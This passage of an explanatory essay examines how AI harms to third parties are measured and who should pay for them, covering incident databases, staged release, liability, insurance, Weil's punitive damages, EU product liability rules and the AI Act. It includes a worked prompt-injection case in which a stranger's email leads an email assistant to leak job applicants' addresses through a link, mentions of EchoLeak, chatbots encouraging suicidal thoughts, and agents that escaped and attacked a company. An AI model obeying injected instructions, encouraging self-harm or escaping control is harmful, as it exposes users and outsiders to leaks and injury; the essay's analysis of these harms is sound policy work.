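Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on conversations in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. A search of one database found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Six of the twelve concerned individuals, three were safety tests, and three were composite accounts, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about its users. The estimated number of harmful conversations rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Most of that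 increase probably came from the composite accounts, so it may reflect what organisations published more than changes in chatbots.

Comparing the number of reported harms across two years is safer than trusting either year's total, but only if the share of harms reported stays about the same, which it often doesn't. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public interest in AI inflates the count, while incidents that have become routine attract less coverage. Companies' own figures also depend on how much they spend on detection.

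News coverage favours sudden and dramatic events. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) adds that an incident can take months to enter a database. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slow harms such as dependency rarely produce a reportable event. Every account in the study came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, none directly from a child.

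Databases also tend to lack the details that would explain an incident. None of the 487 records in *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) has information about which tools the agent could use, so nobody can use the registry to test how much permissions contribute to harm. The registry also rarely includes controls that worked. Developers and deployers can collect much fuller records, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders can't analyse the causes of an incident if those records stay private. Even with the records, investigators may struggle to reproduce an incident. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop observed that a model can respond differently to similar conditions.

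Companies volunteer little information about AI incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared AI incidents with what 328 companies had told investors in filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Of the 1,901 incidents with filings from both before and after, the companies reported fewer than 2%. Their filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to social systems, such as the supply of news.

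For example, changes to Google's search algorithms in 2024 cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80%, but its parent company's filings mentioned no risk of that type before or afterwards. Companies write these filings to inform investors, so the filings aren't evidence of what the companies knew. But an outsider who relied on them would learn far more about failures that threaten the company than about harm to everyone else.

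### Going to look

A field study can include people who never use the product. For an email assistant, researchers could switch it on in some randomly chosen offices and record how long people elsewhere spend on the emails those offices send. The recipients would have to cooperate, and the study would have to last long enough for habits to change. One participant in the NIST workshops complained that an organisation can take months to approve such a study, and that the product may have changed by then. Pop-up surveys are quicker, but another participant expected people to ignore them or answer only when unhappy.

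Auditors check a system in use against a stated standard. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) describe how auditors' access to a system depends on who they are. A company's own staff can examine the model and its training data. Outside researchers can usually only try inputs and study the outputs, but they and users may notice failures that never occurred in the company's tests.

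Full access to a system doesn't settle what standard it should meet. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in the US criminal justice system to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often. The developer replied that a given score meant the same risk in every group.

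Both can be true. Suppose a tool flags 50 of 100 people in one group and 20 of 100 in another, and in each group 70% of those flagged and 10% of the rest go on to reoffend. Flagged people are then equally likely to reoffend in both groups. But the tool wrongly flags 15 of the 60 people in the first group who don't reoffend (25%), and only 6 of the 78 in the second (8%). An audit can measure both kinds of fairness, but someone has to decide which matters more.

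Auditors can at least ask deployers directly about effects on people who aren't their customers. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes a question for deployers about how they determine whom the system benefits and harms in real use. If a deployer can't answer, it has probably measured only the effects on its customers.

### Releasing in stages

A company can also give a new version to a small share of users, watch for trouble, and withdraw it if needed. If the new version handles 1% of a billion daily queries, a failure that happens once in a million queries, too rare for most tests to catch, will occur about ten times a day. Even a very small release can help. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model exposed failures that its evaluations had missed.

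A staged release limits the damage only if the harm appears before the next stage. Suppose a product reaches 1 million people in the first week, 10 million in the second and 100 million in the third. If it deletes files on the first day, the company can stop the rollout after exposing 1 million people. If it creates a harmful habit that takes six weeks to notice, all 100 million will have been using it for four weeks by then. A small release also won't show what happens to a job market once every applicant has the tool.

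Withdrawing a model doesn't undo the effects it has already had. OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o in about a day, but by then people had already followed advice from the version it withdrew.

### Is release the best test?

Defenders of releasing models to learn from their use argue that problems surface early and that developers can then correct them. OpenAI says no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers need to combine testing with limited release, close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back. This argument is hard to dispute for costs that depend on how people respond to a product.

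But releasing a product reveals only the costs that somebody measures. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings, for example, did not include feedback from users' relatives. If nobody collects evidence from people who don't use a product, it can impose costs on them for years and still look like a success.

Critics also object that the public bears the harm from the experiment. People who receive an assistant's emails, unlike volunteers in a drug trial, have not agreed to take part. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that companies that neglect precautions may win the race to release in the short term but harm society in the long term. In an invented example, another month of testing would cost the developer $2 million in sales and its users $1 million in lost benefits. It would prevent $5 million of harm, of which the developer would bear $1 million. Waiting would leave society as a whole $2 million better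 off but the developer $1 million worse off, so the developer releases the product without the extra testing.

Some releases are also permanent. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and one participant in the NIST workshops called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Open weights let outsiders examine the model, which makes some faults easier to find, but a faulty model is harder to recall. It is less clear whether changes in people's habits are permanent. People who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became less lonely, which suggests that some effects can fade. But withdrawing a chatbot wouldn't supply the answers that programmers never posted on Stack Overflow.

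Learning by release therefore works best when harm is small, appears quickly, can be undone, and comes to the attention of someone who can stop it. An assistant that only drafts emails nearly meets these conditions, but one that sends them by itself does not, because the recipients bear much of the harm and the developer may never hear from them. For catastrophic harms, such as an AI-enabled biological weapon, the first failure could leave little opportunity to learn.

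### What developers promise to look for

That last concern is one reason developers publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%. Nine of the twelve scored 10% or less on monitoring for new risks after release.

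Meta and Cohere scored highest, at 50% each, for having a process to identify new risks. Meta also scored 75% for adding newly found risks to its later assessments. However, its process starts only when a model can carry out an entire threat scenario, so it could miss dangers that fall short of that. No company committed to open-ended testing for kinds of risk that nobody had yet identified.

The scores measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises. OpenAI, for instance, already uses its deployment simulation to look for new kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed.

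Higher scores would still leave most externalities uncounted, because most of the frameworks cover only two to four kinds of danger, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A company could monitor all of those dangers perfectly without counting the hours that curl's maintainers spend checking reports.

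## Who should pay for harm to third parties

Even if a company counted those hours, curl's maintainers would still lose the time. Governments and courts can use taxes, liability, compulsory insurance or direct rules to shift the cost of a harm onto those who cause it, and sometimes the parties can agree by contract who pays. These remedies require different information, so they suit different harms.

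### Five ways to shift a cost

A tax on a harmful activity should equal the harm that one more unit does to outsiders. The government does not need to know who suffers, but it must be able to count the units and estimate the average harm. A tax therefore suits crawler traffic or a data centre's load on the grid better than leaks, which range from harmless to ruinous. The estimate can be badly wrong. In the layoff model, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and a tax of $30 per automated task would cut the share of tasks that the seven firms automate from 65% to 35%, the level that maximises their joint profit. If workers spent only 1% of their income on those products, the tax needed to maximise joint profit would be 60 cents.

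Private organisations can levy charges too. In the earlier bug bounty example, a report that took three minutes to write was worth submitting if it had a 0.2% chance of winning $1,000. If the project took a $40 deposit and kept it whenever a report proved false, a report would need about a 4% chance to be worth submitting. If reports only just broke even, maintainers would check about 25 for each real flaw instead of 500. The deposit would also deter honest reporters who can't spare $40.

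Liability makes whoever caused a harm compensate the victim afterwards. Nobody has to estimate the harm in advance, but the victim must notice it, find out who caused it and prove it, and the party responsible must be able to pay. Liability suits large, visible losses, such as a supplier's loss on an unwanted order.

Insurance turns a rare, large liability into a regular premium. An insurer that can tell careful deployers from careless ones can charge more for risky choices, such as giving an agent permission to delete live data. The insurer needs data on past claims to set the price, and it needs failures to be mostly independent. If all the firms it covers use the same model, a single fault could cause all of them to file claims on the same day.

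Direct rules require or forbid something before any harm occurs, so a regulator has to know which precaution works and roughly what it costs. They suit harms that money can't repair, such as sexual images of children, and cases where the precaution is obvious, such as keeping test data apart from live data.

Bargaining works when there are few parties, they know one another, and they agree on who has which rights. The Wikimedia Foundation can sell Amazon a feed of its content, and a data centre can sign a contract to pay for its power lines. But people who receive email from a hundred million AI assistants can't negotiate with each sender.

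### The cheapest way to stop one leak

Harm is reciprocal, as Coase argued, so knowing who caused it doesn't settle who should pay. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi suggested placing the loss on the "least-cost avoider", the party that could have avoided it most cheaply. That party will then prevent the harm whenever prevention costs less than the harm.

Suppose recruitment agencies use an email assistant. One recruiter, tired of approval requests, lets it act without asking and connects a tool that previews web pages. A stranger sends an email instructing the assistant to put job applicants' home addresses into a web link. When the tool opens the link, the stranger receives the addresses. Across all the assistant's customers, leaks like this cost applicants an average of $100,000 a year in total, and any one of the precautions below would stop them.

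| Who | Precaution | Cost per year (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to ignore such instructions | $400,000 |
| Deployer | Block outside links in the assistant's output | $15,000 |
| Tool maker | Open only links on an approved list | $20,000 |
| Users | Check every action before it happens | $250,000 |

Here the deployer should pay. But if customers need outside links, and blocking them destroys $150,000 of value, the tool maker becomes the least-cost avoider. If the same training would protect 50 similar products, it costs only $8,000 per product, and the developer should pay. If 5,000 users could each prevent the leak by spending a minute on a setting, their time would cost $2,500 at $30 an hour, making them the least-cost avoiders in theory. In practice, many would never find the setting, and the deployer could make the safer choice the default.

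The principle doesn't identify a single party who should pay when each precaution prevents only some of the harm. For example, the deployer's block might stop half the leaks, and the tool maker's list might stop half of the rest.

| Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Deployer only | $15,000 | $50,000 | $65,000 |
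| Tool maker only | $20,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| Both | $35,000 | $25,000 | $60,000 |

Both firms should act. If the law puts the whole loss on the deployer, the tool maker has no reason to act. Splitting the loss equally doesn't work either. Once the tool maker has its list, the deployer's block would prevent another $25,000 of harm but save the deployer only $12,500, which is less than the block costs. Likewise, if the deployer acts first, the tool maker would save less than its list costs.

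A negligence rule could get both firms to act by making a firm pay the full loss if it skipped a worthwhile precaution. But the court would have to know what each precaution costs and achieves. The applicants would also bear the remaining $25,000, because neither firm would be at fault. Contracts between the firms can correct some mistakes in the law, since a deployer that has to pay can demand a safer tool. EchoLeak was simpler in this respect because Microsoft owned both Copilot and Teams.

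### Where liability runs out

Someone who loses a minute to an unwanted email loses 50 cents at a wage of $30 an hour, and won't sue over it. A million such people lose $500,000 together, but a lawyer would have to find them before suing on their behalf.

Causation is even harder to prove. Suppose 100 people in a group would suffer a harm without a product, and 140 suffer it with the product. The product caused 40 cases, but the chance that it caused any particular victim's harm is only 29%. If courts require proof that the product more likely than not caused the harm, and nothing else distinguishes the victims, all 140 lose and the company pays nothing for the 40 cases it caused. If the total rises to 250 instead, the chance is 60%, so all 250 could win and the company would pay for 100 cases it did not cause.

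Large harms can also exceed what a company can pay. Suppose a company with $1 billion in assets and insurance has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the company's expected payment is only $1 million, so it won't spend $2 million a year to remove the risk. It would make the same choice if the damage were $100 billion. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes this point about an AI system that kills a million people.

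### Weil's punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes charging companies for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens, by making them pay extra damages when a smaller accident occurs. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for companies to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

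A simplified version shows how this could work. Let q be the yearly chance of an accident that does compensable damage D, and u the chance of a catastrophe that does damage K, for which nobody could collect. The expected harm is qD + uK. If the company pays only after the smaller accident, the award has to be

D + uK/q

With q = 1%, D = $10 million, u = one in a million and K = $10 trillion, the award is $1.01 billion. The company's expected payment is then $10.1 million a year, the same as the expected harm.

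Nobody can measure u, and if the court's estimate of it is ten times too high, the award will be nearly ten times too high. Companies might also suppress small accidents without reducing the danger of a large one. If a company halved q and the award stayed the same, its expected payment would fall by half while the risk of catastrophe remained. Weil concedes the problem in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He proposes larger awards where preventing the small accident would also tend to prevent the catastrophe.

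American law is another obstacle. In 2003, the US Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the extra damages in this example are 100 times the compensation. The award could also bankrupt the company. A Harvard College (2026) announcement of a talk by Weil describes a broader framework, in which companies would pay for harm without proof of negligence and would need more insurance as their models gained dangerous capabilities. Insurers would have few past claims to use in setting premiums.

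Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability as a gap-filler until governments regulate. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the core problem. The gap-filler view seems stronger for catastrophes, because a court can award damages before one only if a smaller accident happens first, and there may not be one.

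### What victims can claim in Europe

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of carelessness, whether or not the victim is a customer. It covers software, including AI systems that run online. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An older product can also come under the new rules if an update changes it substantially.

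However, they can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the loss or corruption of data. Property used only for work doesn't count, nor does any data used for work. Leaks, discrimination and purely financial losses don't count by themselves. Most of these externalities therefore fall outside the Directive. The families of people who died could use it if it covered such a case, but the job applicants, the displaced translator and curl's maintainers could not.

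The Directive does not treat information as a product, so even after a death, a court may have to decide whether a chatbot's harmful answer is a fault in the software or only information. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper containing wrong health advice was not a defective product.

For the damage it covers, the Directive removes some of the usual obstacles to compensation. If a defective component made the product defective, the victim can claim the full amount from the maker of the component or the maker of the product, and the two companies can then divide the cost. A hacker's involvement doesn't reduce what they owe, though the victim's own carelessness can. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the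 company can try to rebut that.

A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. But that time includes the period when the product is under the manufacturer's control, and a company keeps control as long as it can update the software. Passing tests before release therefore doesn't excuse a developer from learning about defects afterwards.

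National laws are at different stages. Germany published its new Product Liability Act on 27 October. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) notes that German courts will also be able to order outsiders, such as suppliers, to disclose evidence. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that Britain is still consulting on whether to treat software as a product.

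The applicants whose addresses leaked would have to rely on the EU's data protection law, which provides compensation for breaches and can make each responsible organisation liable for the whole loss. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) reports that the European Commission withdrew a separate proposed AI Liability Directive in late 2025, which left other claims mostly to national law.

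### Duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets rules for companies but gives victims no general right to compensation. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act's roles, which differ from the usual meanings of developer and deployer. A company that builds an assistant on someone else's model and sells it under its own name is a "provider". The agency that uses the assistant is a "deployer", but someone using AI for purely personal purposes is not. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) point out in *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* that the boundary between the two roles is rarely clear in practice.

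| What the duty attaches to | Who must act | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with systemic risk | Its provider | Test it, reduce systemic risks, secure it, report serious incidents | August 2025 |
| High-risk system | Its provider | Manage risks, monitor it after release, report serious incidents | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Use of a high-risk system | Its deployer | Follow instructions, arrange human oversight, monitor it, keep logs | December 2027 or August 2028 |

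Systemic risk means large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than a set amount of computation, the kind of threshold that Narayanan and Kapoor criticised. High-risk systems include hiring software. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* reports that the rules for high-risk systems have been postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into other products.

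A "serious incident" is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition might cover a leak of addresses, but it would not cover wasted time, even if the total reached a million minutes.

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned certain AI systems that create sexual images of real people without consent, or of children. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), providers may still develop a model that can make such images, but they may not release a system intended for that purpose, or one that foreseeably and repeatably produces such images without reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for that purpose. The ban on images made without consent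 covers only realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexual activity, so it would not have covered many of Grok's pictures of women in bikinis.

The Act exempts research and testing before release, except tests in real-world conditions. If OpenAI's escaped agents had attacked a European company, OpenAI could have argued that the exemption applied. The product liability rules have a similar gap, because a manufacturer is not liable for a product it neither placed on the market nor put into service.

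### American states and courts

Three relevant California laws have been in force since January 2026. SB 53 requires large developers of AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. AB 316 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation. SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000.

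In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most claims proceed in a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also let claims proceed against Google, which had allegedly helped integrate the underlying models. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no final judgment on who was liable.

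### The case against strict rules

A rule can prevent harm and still leave people worse off, because they lose the value of the feature it forbids. In the earlier example, removing the email assistant's permission to send had that result.

Rules also burden small deployers most. A compulsory audit costing $50,000 a year comes to five cents per user for a product with a million users and $50 per user for one with a thousand. If small firms drop out, more customers will depend on the same few suppliers, which makes correlated failures worse. Terren (2025), in *Beyond Safe Models*, objects that the AI Act puts a multinational with its own lawyers in the same risk class as a small recruitment platform using an off-the-shelf tool. But he also thinks the Act's requirements for deployers are too weak, because they are mostly procedural and don't test whether an organisation can use a system responsibly.

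The Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) reports a similar concern from the German chambers of commerce, which warned that the draft product liability law could make products more expensive and expose trade secrets. The national consumer federation wanted stronger rights to evidence and, if future cases showed a need, a compensation scheme funded by industry.

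Lawmakers may also set rules before anyone knows how to follow them. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI partly because the technical standards were late and compliance had proved more burdensome than expected. But the delay leaves people who apply for jobs through stand-alone hiring software without the AI Act's protections for 16 months longer than first planned.

The original AI Act, passed in 2024, did not specifically ban systems that undress people in photos. Lawmakers added the ban only after such systems had spread. The ban requires "reasonable and adequate" safeguards instead of a particular filter, so the standard can rise as the technology improves. This flexibility also makes it less clear what companies must do, and small companies without lawyers will find that uncertainty hardest to manage.
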